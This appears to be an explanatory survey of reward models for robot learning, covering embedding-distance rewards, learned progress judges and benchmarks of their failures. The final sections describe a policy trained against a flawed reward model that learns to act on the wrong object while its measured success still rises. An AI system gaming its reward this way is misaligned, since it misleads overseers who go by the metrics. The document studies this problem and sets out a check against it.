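The part in square brackets is shaping, and the rest is a small reward for being close to the goal. The best policy under this reward is therefore the best one for raw embedding distance, which may not be the best for the task. In the cup example, the plain changes have a discounted total of 0.21, versus 0 for staying still, so the arm should regrip. With γ = 0.5, the total is −0.17 and the arm should stay still, because discounting shrinks the later gains more than the early losses. A real regrip can take dozens of steps, so the same reversal is possible with γ = 0.9.

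### Where embedding distance goes wrong

With shaping, detours don't lower the total reward, but many methods use each step's reward separately. VIP's weighted imitation, for example, copies each step with a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, so it gives little weight to letting go of a badly held cup, even though the task requires it. Liang and colleagues also give the example of pulling back to regrip, which an embedding distance can score as lost progress.

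Changes in the camera or background can move the embedding more than progress on the task does. With the robot and task unchanged, the humanoid trained on CLIP's reward knelt in 36 per cent of attempts with the simulator's original graphics, 91 per cent with more realistic textures, and 100 per cent with a better camera position as well. A reward for driving a small simulated car up a hill also failed until the researchers gave the hill and the car realistic textures. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, warn that goal images are also sensitive to changes in the objects' appearance, the layout of the scene and the robot's body, so a picture of the cup on a tidy shelf may be a poor goal once the shelf is cluttered.

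The opposite failure occurs when the difference that matters is small. Trained on CLIP's reward, the humanoid put its hands on its hips in only 64 per cent of attempts and never learned to cross its arms. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not tell them apart. (The humanoid also failed to stand on one leg, but that may have been physically impossible because its feet are round.) A similarity score for the whole image also averages away details such as whether a peg is fully in its hole, so some newer methods first locate the relevant objects and compare those.

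When the goal is given as text, another problem is that models like CLIP can treat the sentence as a bag of words, according to research reviewed in *FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023). They recognise a person and a hat but may miss that the person is wearing the hat. "Put the cup on the box" could therefore get nearly the same score as "put the box on the cup". The order of actions can also be lost, because the embeddings of "do A then B" and "do B then A" are very close.

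For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues describe image-text similarity as a rough guide to meaning, not a calibrated measure of progress. If one sentence scores 0.3 and another 0.25, the first task is not necessarily closer to completion. Before using the scores as rewards, developers often have to rescale them, set thresholds or rewrite the prompts.

### Counting the steps that remain

If the trouble is that visual closeness differs from progress, a network can learn to predict progress directly. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on robot demonstrations. It learned both to copy the demonstrated actions and to predict how many steps remained until the goal. If d is the expected number of remaining steps, the reward is

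r_t = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

An attempt counts as successful when d falls below a small threshold, so the same prediction also detects success. A frozen copy of the model supplies the reward while another copy practises as the policy.

In the cup example, demonstrators who regrip the cup in five steps would teach the model that d falls from 5 to 0. Each step of the detour then earns 1, and staying still earns 0. The predicted number of steps behaved similarly in a simulated task where one robot arm had to insert a peg into a socket held by the other. It rose when the arm accidentally dropped the peg, and stayed high after the arm picked the peg up at a bad angle. It fell when the arm dropped the peg again, because the arm could now grip it correctly.

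The negative of the number of remaining steps is the demonstrators' value function for a reward of −1 per step. Like VIP's reward, this one therefore splits into a shaping term and a small reward for being in a good situation. Here a good situation is one from which the demonstrators would finish quickly, so the reward keeps the policy near behaviour they know how to complete. The policy need not copy their inefficiencies, though. In a toy navigation test, the demonstrations visited five unnecessary waypoints before the goal, but the policy soon learned to take nearly direct routes.

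The main experiments used robots that push coloured blocks around a table. In simulation, adding 10 per cent more robot time for practice raised the success rate from 45 to 75 per cent, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60. On real robots, the success rate rose from about 62 per cent to 87 or 88 per cent after roughly 20 hours of practice. One person supervised three or four robots at a time, mostly to put back fallen blocks and reset stations. Robots that started with a fifth of the available demonstrations and then practised succeeded much more often than a policy that had imitated four fifths of them.

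The reward also worked when the researchers replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which tends to spin when a robot pushes it off-centre. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63 to 85 per cent, although the demonstrations contained no bananas. Pretraining on images and text together seems to matter for this kind of reward. In simulation, a reward model pretrained this way produced better policies with 20 per cent of the demonstrations than a model with separately pretrained vision and language parts did with 80 per cent.

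The predicted number of steps remaining is unreliable when the robot gets into trouble that no demonstration contains, or when the cameras can't show how far the task has progressed. In the peg task, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small bonus from the simulator when it did. They also found that the success rate could fall if practice continued after performance peaked.

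A model trained on time may also learn to recognise typical movements without checking their effects. It can still predict well, because in successful demonstrations later nearly always means closer to completion. Liang and colleagues point out that such a model can reward pulling back to regrip whether or not it helps. The next section describes tests for this problem.

### Ranking possible goals

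Another approach keeps embedding distance but improves the choice of goal. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) starts from a sentence and uses a vision-language model to find a goal image among the robot's experiences. The model compares images from recent attempts with the best goal so far. If it rates a new image as showing the task closer to completion, the image joins a list of up to ten candidates.

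Because the model makes mistakes, the system repeatedly has it compare pairs of candidate images and rates each image using the Elo system from chess, which predicts each result with a rescaled Bradley-Terry formula. An image's rating rises when it does better than predicted and falls when it does worse, so later comparisons can correct an occasional error. Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated image becomes the goal. The reward is the negative distance to this goal in the embedding of an autoencoder trained on the robot's own images. The system also recalculates the rewards of all stored experience, as PEBBLE does.

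In two classic control problems and five Meta-World tasks, GoalLadder averaged about 95 per cent success. RL-VLM-F, which trains a reward model on a vision-language model's preferences, reached about 45 per cent with the same number of queries. Unmodified CLIP failed on most tasks. On the Meta-World tasks, GoalLadder needed about 4,500 queries on average, whereas PEBBLE needed about 15,000 error-free labels to perform as well. GoalLadder also did better than the hand-written reward at opening a drawer, because policies trained on that reward sometimes reached for the handle without pulling it.

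These averages come from three runs per task, all in simulation with a fixed scene. That setting suits an autoencoder, whose distances are most useful when little changes except the robot and the object. Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity could be a poor guide in other settings, and that a single image must be able to show progress or success. This rules out tasks such as walking or stirring.

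The ladder could help with detours, but only for a while. If the vision-language model ranks a cup gripped by its side above one gripped by the rim, the side grip becomes the goal and the arm earns more reward as it approaches that grip. Once a picture of the cup on the shelf ranks highest, the reward again depends only on visual distance to that picture, and an arm that starts with a bad grip loses reward for letting go.

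## Can one trained model judge every task?

A general reward model can learn to detect from a video whether the robot has completed the instructed task, whereas an embedding distance measures how a scene looks. By late 2026, the best of these models could rank finished rollouts well enough to select good training data, but none could reliably detect from moment to moment whether the robot was getting closer to its goal or further away.

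RoboReward and Robometer, both from 2026, are two such judges built on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. Both have to deal with a shortage of failed attempts to learn from, because large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

### Making failures out of successes

RoboReward gives a finished rollout one grade. Lee and colleagues defined the grades by the final state of the scene:

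| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the goal |
| 2 | A small change, not enough to count as real progress |
| 3 | Good progress, but major requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Lee and colleagues chose this five-level scale after testing three judges as rewards on three simulated arm tasks. They trained one judge to answer yes or no, one to estimate progress continuously and one to estimate it in five levels. Policies trained with either progress judge did almost as well as those trained with the simulator's success label, while those trained with the yes-or-no judge did clearly worse. They preferred five levels to a continuous score because people can apply them more consistently. More accurate judges also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between the judge's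 accuracy and the policy's success rate.

The training data came from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Open X-Embodiment is a pool of about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. It supplied only successes, which all received grade 5. In RoboArena, people test policies on one type of robot arm and score each rollout from 0 to 100. It supplied both successes and natural failures.

Lee and colleagues then created more failure examples from the successful demonstrations. One method changes only the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no success if it is to clean the pot. Language and vision-language models write the new instructions, and a final check discards examples whose grade does not fit. The other method only cuts the video short, so a rollout might end with the pepper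 still in the gripper. The full training set had 45,072 graded examples.

On the team's own benchmark, leaving the artificial failures out of training raised the mean error of the 4-billion-parameter version from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. Leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. On RoboArena's natural rollouts, however, the error was about the same with artificial failures (0.806) as without them (0.797). Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures help the model cover more robots and scenes. But the benchmark's other failures come from the same two methods, so these results do not show how well the model would judge natural failures on those other robots.

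### Twenty-two models on the same test

The benchmark contains 2,831 examples whose grades a person had checked, with task descriptions that do not appear in the training set. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on it, including these:

| Model | Mean error, all examples | Mean error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
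| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, unmodified | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B was therefore wrong by about two thirds of a grade on average. It beat the unmodified model by 0.227 grades overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. GPT-5's mean error ranged from 0.28 grades on one group of videos to 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 grades on a set of two-armed tasks.

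To see whether these errors matter in practice, the researchers used three rewards to improve a pretrained policy on a real robot arm. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the two models gave grades from 1 to 5. Neither of the two tasks had appeared in training.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
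| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between 80 and 90 per cent is only two attempts. The gap in results between the two models is much larger, even though their mean errors differed by only a quarter of a grade. The arm learned to move the monkey with one model and barely improved with the other.

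### Progress, success and comparison in one network

RoboReward was designed to grade a rollout once, at the end. Robometer scores every frame. For each one it estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete, and when it receives two videos it also predicts which performs the task better. Training minimises the sum of the three losses:

loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss

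For a successful demonstration of T frames, the target for progress at frame t is simply

p_t = t / T

so the middle frame has a target of 0.5. This label costs nothing, but it makes no sense for a failed rollout. If an arm drops a cup halfway through and then gropes around for it, the last frame does not show a finished task. *Robometer* gets round this by comparing the failure with a successful demonstration of the same task. The network learns that the demonstration is better, and nobody has to say how much progress the failed attempt made.

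Successful videos can also provide comparisons. Robometer's training pairs a video of the instructed task with a video of some other task, and the second video gets a progress target of 0 throughout. It also pairs a normal clip with one that runs partly or wholly backwards, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part. The network receives eight frames from each clip, so it cannot use length to judge quality.

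The training set has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulated tasks. The team tested the trained model on 976 new recordings from three universities. Their main measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs a judge orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. It is about 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering.

| Training | Kendall's τ | Final score for successes minus failures |
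|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed rollouts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed rollouts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

RoboReward's two versions scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same recordings. Robometer scored 0.55 when the team trained it on RoboReward's data, so its design and its own larger dataset both seem to have contributed to its lead.

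The team also used both models to improve a pretrained policy on a real arm. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer, after at most 45 minutes of training, and to 55 per cent with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and did not rise with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to RoboReward, because the team used its smaller version and also used it to decide when to end an attempt, which Lee and colleagues had not designed it to do.

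### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Developers usually test progress scores with value-order correlation, or VOC. They take a successful rollout, score its frames and calculate the correlation between the scores v and the times t:

VOC = corr( (v₁, …, v_n), (t₁, …, t_n) )

VOC measures how well a judge's scores correlate with time. Later frames of a successful rollout are normally closer to completion, so a good judge's scores should rise. But a clock that outputs t/T without looking at the video gets a correlation of exactly 1, because its scores are a linear function of t. Liang and colleagues tested such a clock, and it scored higher on VOC than every real judge. Some researchers correlate ranks instead of values, but a clock gets 1 on that version too.

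An accurate judge can have a lower VOC than one that only tracks elapsed time. Suppose an arm drops a cup, picks it up and puts it on the shelf. True progress at six evenly spaced moments might be 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A judge that reported exactly these numbers would have a VOC of 0.82.

The clock is useless as a reward because it gives every rollout the same final score, so its Kendall's τ is 0, and its score never falls after a setback. A trained model may behave partly like a clock without anyone noticing. Robometer's progress targets for successful demonstrations are clock readings, and its VOC was 0.93 when the model was trained on progress alone. Adding comparisons and failures raised VOC only to 0.94 but doubled Kendall's τ.

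*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge is only tracking elapsed time by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards. The judge's score should rise in the first half and fall in the second. The measure correlates the scores with the expected direction in each half, then averages the two correlations. A judge whose score simply rises with time gets +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which average to 0.

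| Judge | Ordinary VOC | Forwards-and-backwards test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| TOPReward with a 32B model | 0.94 | 0.25 |

TOPReward, which uses a general model's probability that the task is complete, does very well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Robometer does well on both, but it was trained on reversed videos, which look different from real setbacks. A dropped cup falls and rolls, whereas a cup in a reversed video moves back along the path the arm took.

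### Two benchmarks with real setbacks

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 real-robot videos covering 52 tasks and five robots. Learned policies made all the attempts, so the failures happened naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot undoes a part it had completed. The team tested 27 judges: 19 reward models built for robots, seven general vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

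The benchmark concentrates on four situations in which the usual signs of success are misleading:

| Situation | Example | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes a table but the stain remains | Scores it below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts an object in the wrong place | Scores it below a correct placement |
| Achievement later lost | The robot knocks over a shelf after putting books on it | Lowers the score |
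| Hidden view | The camera does not show where the object ended up | Reports that it cannot tell |

RoboValue, released a month earlier, has 2,792 test recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, 15 of them simulated. People steered the robots by remote control and made deliberate errors, which they then ignored, corrected, or tried and failed to correct. The staged failures may look less natural than those in RRM-Bench-1K, but they allow closer comparisons because several recordings share the same initial error.

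### Choosing among finished rollouts

The best judges in RRM-Bench-1K were good at ranking finished attempts at the same task. In 28 tasks whose attempts differed in completeness, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85 per cent of the time. Flora-Rewarder, a robot reward model with 27 billion parameters, did so 75 per cent of the time. TOPReward did so 38 per cent of the time, which is below the 44 per cent expected from random choice.

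Liang and colleagues also used the judges as filters, keeping the 10% of attempts with the highest final scores. Separately, they counted how many failed attempts in the first two situations scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task.

| Judge | Complete successes in the top tenth | Failures scored like a success |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 9% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 3% |
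| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 6% |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 72% |

A random tenth would have contained 47 per cent complete successes, so filtering with VLAC-8B was no better than choosing at random. The second column is based on only 34 failures, but the differences between the judges are large.

The same models lead in RoboValue. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder each scored a success above a failure in about 90 per cent of pairs, and Robometer did so in 81 per cent. RoboReward seems to do much worse in RoboValue than in RRM-Bench-1K. In RRM-Bench-1K, 93 per cent of the attempts that its 4B version ranked in the top tenth were complete successes, but in RoboValue the same version scored the success higher in only 28 per cent of pairs. Much of this gap may come from ties, which RoboValue counts as mistakes and which are common when a model has only five possible grades. A model that produces many ties can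 still work as a filter, as long as its top grades go mostly to real successes.

Several of these judges are already useful for building a training set. Ranking attempts is easier than judging each one separately, as in FailBench, because a ranking does not need a cut-off between success and failure.

### Right action, wrong object

The judges were much less reliable when the robot moved smoothly but did not follow the instruction. RRM-Bench-1K contains 54 moments when the reference score fell because the robot had put something in the wrong place. General models that compared the frames before and after detected between 4 and 35 per cent of them, but at most 6 per cent when given the whole video in order. Some robot reward models did better, but none detected more than half. The general models were better at detecting drops and failed releases. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like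 progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction.

RoboValue tests the same ability by keeping a successful video and changing one part of the instruction: the object, the action, the place or a constraint such as which arm to use. The judge passes if the true instruction produces a larger rise in score than any of the four altered ones. A judge that scored the five instructions at random would pass 20 per cent of the time.

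| Judge | Passed |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 70% |
| RynnValue-4B | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47% |
| Robometer | 29% |
| RoboReward 8B | 13% |

Robometer passed 82 per cent of the time when the false instructions came from entirely different tasks, the kind of contrast used in its training. It did worst when the false instruction changed the object, scoring the true instruction higher only 54 per cent of the time. RoboReward was trained on altered instructions, but it often gave the true and false versions the same grade.

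A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit this weakness. Liang and colleagues cite CriticHack, a benchmark in which training against a fixed reward model can raise both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures.

### Noticing when progress is lost

A dense reward has to fall when things go wrong. To test whether the judges' scores do, Liang and colleagues looked at 17,381 one-second intervals in which the reference score changed. It fell in 1,702 of them, or about one in ten. For each judge, they measured how many of these falls it detected and how many of its detections were correct.

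| Judge | Falls noticed | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, seeing the whole video | 24% | 74% |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 49% | 15% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 47% | 17% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 4% | 21% |

No judge was good at both detecting falls in progress and avoiding false alarms. Many robot reward models detected more falls only because their scores fluctuated. The typical one's scores fell in a quarter of the intervals in which the task had advanced. Training on such scores would penalize a policy for many good actions. General models given the whole video produced fewer false alarms but missed at least three quarters of the falls.

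Liang and colleagues score each judge with a measure that weights rises and falls equally. Always answering "progress" scored 0.474, higher than half of the 18 robot reward models tested with a single camera. The best score in the main comparison was 0.632, from GPT-6.1 Sol comparing two frames.

RoboReward's output stayed the same in 73 per cent of the intervals because five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Flora-Rewarder also uses grades from 1 to 5, but its progress score is an average weighted by the probability of each grade. For example, probabilities of 60 per cent for grade 3 and 40 per cent for grade 4 give an average of 3.4, which becomes (3.4 − 1) / 4 = 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small changes in these probabilities can therefore move the score, though many of the resulting drops in the score are false alarms.

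Most of the falls were small and local. About half came at the end of a failed attempt at part of the task, and another 41 per cent followed a drop or a failed release. Only 66 reversed something the robot had fully achieved. Robometer detected 55 per cent of these and RoboReward detected none, but all 66 came from seven rollouts, which is too few to rank the models with confidence.

Robometer usually gives a successful video a lower score when it runs backwards, but it missed about three quarters of the real setbacks in RRM-Bench-1K, so a reversed video is an incomplete test. The tests also differ in timescale, with RoboValue measuring the trend over half a video and RRM-Bench-1K measuring changes from second to second. A judge could therefore get the overall trend right and still not reliably identify which action caused a problem.

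Liu and colleagues examined how judges' scores change when a robot makes a mistake. The score should fall at the mistake, rise while the robot tries to correct it, and then keep rising if the correction works or fall again if it doesn't. If the robot ignores the mistake, the score should not recover. Among judges that had not seen a demonstration of the task, the best got the whole pattern right in 34 per cent of cases, compared with about 17 per cent for choosing each direction at random. Several judges raised their scores during a recovery attempt but did not lower them when the attempt failed. On both benchmarks, judges gave credit for purposeful activity whether or not it achieved anything.

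A judge also needs to remember what the robot has already done. An arm putting three cups on a shelf returns to the table with an empty gripper after each one, and a camera pointed only at the table might show nearly the same picture every time. On recordings with repeated scenes like this, Robometer's scores had almost no correlation with progress (0.02), while GPT-6.1 Sol's reached 0.90. RoboReward 8B's reached 0.82, but these recordings all end in success, so a score based only on elapsed time would again reach 1.

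### When the camera misses the decisive moment

RRM-Bench-1K labels each camera view by how much of the relevant evidence it shows. About a third of the videos show only part of that evidence. Nearly every judge became less accurate when Liang and colleagues replaced a sufficient view of an attempt with a poorer view of the same attempt.

They also tested 22 videos that showed no evidence about the task. When six of the seven general models compared two frames from these videos, they reported progress between 55 and 99 per cent of the time. This was partly because the prompt required a choice between forwards and backwards even when the evidence was unclear. When the same models scored a whole video and could repeat a number, their scores stayed nearly constant.

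A constant score is a sensible response when the evidence is missing, but a training program cannot distinguish it from a judgement that the robot is making no progress. None of the 27 judges could report that evidence was missing. If a reward model had an output like the "can't tell" option for human raters, the training program could ignore the score or request another camera view.

Extra camera views already make some models more accurate. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine, which has separate inputs for different cameras, improved, as did SOLE-R1. These models did better with a poor main view and two additional cameras than with a good main view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views as tiles in a single image, did not improve.

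### Larger versions are not much better

Making these reward models larger has done little to help them track progress. Within each family that Liang and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger version scored between 0.007 lower and 0.027 higher than the smaller one on the combined measure of rises and falls. RoboValue's overall scores show a similar pattern. RynnValue's 4B version scored 29.6 out of 100 and its 8B version 27.6, while TOPReward scored 17.8 with an 8B model and 20.0 with a 32B model.

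Size did seem to help on RoboReward's own benchmark, where the 4B version had a mean error of 0.845 grades and the 8B version 0.665. On that benchmark, the model gives one grade at the end of each video, and many of the failures are artificial ones like those in the training data. A larger model may learn that task better without getting better at detecting a dropped cup.

These comparisons cover models with at most 32 billion parameters, so much larger ones might still do better. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than most of the specialised models in both benchmarks, but its training also differed and used far more varied data. Liang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to what the judges learn from, how they represent the task, what they can see and how people query them.

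### Careless and unsafe behaviour

A robot can reach its goal in a way no one would want. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) checked whether reward models rank RoboArena's rollouts as people do. They tested ReWiND, which learns from altered demonstrations; GVL, which shows a general model the frames in shuffled order and asks how complete the task is in each; and Robo-Dopamine, which predicts progress between two states. They did not test RoboReward or Robometer.

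All three did fairly well at picking up and placing objects, agreeing with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Agreement fell to roughly 60 to 65 per cent for turning objects and pouring, and to 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. The researchers ranked rollouts by the sum of their scores over time, so differences in length may explain some of the disagreement.

Individual videos show the problem more directly. In one, the robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models gave it high scores. In another, the robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring them, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

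Tian and colleagues blame a lack of examples of failure. An altered demonstration can show a model an unfinished task or a mismatched instruction, but it won't contain a spill or a collision that never happened. They tested real examples by adding descriptions and videos of failed attempts to GVL's prompt. With the videos, GVL's scores agreed better with people's judgments, and fewer were far too high. This required no retraining, so even a small collection of failures could be useful.

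Adding failed rollouts raised Robometer's Kendall's τ from 0.54 to 0.64, which also supports this conclusion. But success labels don't record accidents along the way, so a reward model can learn to penalise them only if someone keeps the recordings and labels what went wrong. Tian and colleagues point out that developers of imitation policies usually filter out such recordings, and that collecting new ones takes robot time and can damage equipment.

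## What happens when a policy is trained against an imperfect reward?

A reward model that ranks finished rollouts well can still be a poor reward for training, because training favours whatever scores highest, including rollouts that the model scores too highly. This can cause reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while the intended behaviour gets worse or an unwanted behaviour becomes more common. Developers usually guard against this by testing whether the reward model separates successes from failures and by watching whether the policy's success rate rises during training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that both checks could pass while a robot policy learned to act on the wrong object more often.

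### The wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it was already partly open. If the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. In most of the other failures, the arm made little progress of any kind.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts. Each training run then gave it 5,040 more attempts with a reward from Robometer, the general robot reward model described in the previous section. At the end of each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability that the task was complete, and that estimate was the reward. Robometer stayed frozen, so it could not learn from the policy's new behaviour. Control runs instead used the simulator's measurement of how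 far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by an average of 9.2 points more than in the control runs (95 per cent interval about 5 to 13). Both sets of runs used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the difference comes from the reward. The success rate also overstates how well the Robometer policies performed. With three more runs included, about half of the gain in success came from attempts in which the arm opened both drawers.

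The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of policy. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3 per cent of attempts with the starting policy, 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's measurement and 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer. The success rate rose under both rewards. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the size of that difference is uncertain, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points.

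RoboReward had already reinforced wrong-object mistakes in *Robometer*'s experiments, and the drawer experiment found the same weakness in Robometer. When the researchers rescored stored videos with the instruction "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer (0.75 against 0.60). With the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell below 0.02. Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

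### Why successes and wrong-object failures grew together

Many training methods maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

E[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here τ is a rollout, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) over rollouts from π. It is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the reward change the policy more.

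The policy that maximises this expression has a simple form:

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ) / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, rearrange the formula to give r(τ) = β log(π_β(τ) / π₀(τ)) + β log Z, and put that into the first expression. The result is

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so no other policy does better than π_β.

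The reward therefore multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. When β is large, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. A type of outcome then becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the rollouts it can replace.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other rollout. Successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all rollouts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With β = 1, the calculation is:

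| Outcome | Starting share | Average score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 23% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 58% |

Successes become more common, and so do wrong-object failures, even though they score slightly below successes. The low-scoring failures become less common. With β = 0.1, the same calculation gives 61 per cent successes and 37 per cent wrong-object failures.

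If β shrinks much further, the small advantage of successes has a much larger effect, and they reach a predicted 96 per cent at β = 0.01. This prediction is unreliable because it assumes that every rollout gets its group's average score. Real scores vary within each group, and when β is small, the few highest-scoring rollouts dominate. In a second drawer study, with a different layout and starting policy, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

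Luo and colleagues also made the prediction with individual scores. They reweighted the starting policy's 512 rollouts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Some mismatch is expected because training can create new behaviour, while reweighting can only change how often existing behaviour occurs.

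### How a good accuracy figure hides the fault

On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, meaning that a random success outscored a random failure 85 per cent of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 0.539, little better than chance. The overall figure is an average of the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others:

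(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

The overall AUROC depends mostly on the common failures, which are easy to recognise. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still be 0.76. In the second drawer study, successes outscored wrong-object failures only 37 per cent of the time, but the overall AUROC was 0.81.

A stricter threshold reduced false positives in *VLAW*, but it would probably not help here. In a related set of drawer rollouts, Robometer's success probability passed 0.6 in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures and 73 per cent of successes. Wrong-object failures also passed more often than successes at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Policies trained on the reward from Robometer's own recipe, which uses the 0.6 threshold, also opened the wrong drawer more often.

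### A check before training

The reweighting formula needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so it can serve as a warning before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the task.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they can replace.

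The fourth step requires some knowledge of the policy. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which a simulated arm had to stack a target cube, colored bright red, on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. Half of the demonstrations showed the target being stacked and half showed the decoy, and the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the target.

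Before training, the researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements. The policy trained with a decoy almost the same red as the target, with a clearly blue decoy, or with both.

| Position of the target | Decoy | Average score, wrong stacks | Average score, correct stacks | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
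| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

With a near-red decoy, Robometer scored stacks higher when the arm took the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there. It therefore rewarded the wrong choice when the decoy was in that position and the correct choice when the target was. In the second arrangement, wrong stacks scored above the low average of 0.34 across all rollouts, so the comparison used for the drawers would have predicted more of them. Using the wrong comparison group can therefore produce a false alarm.

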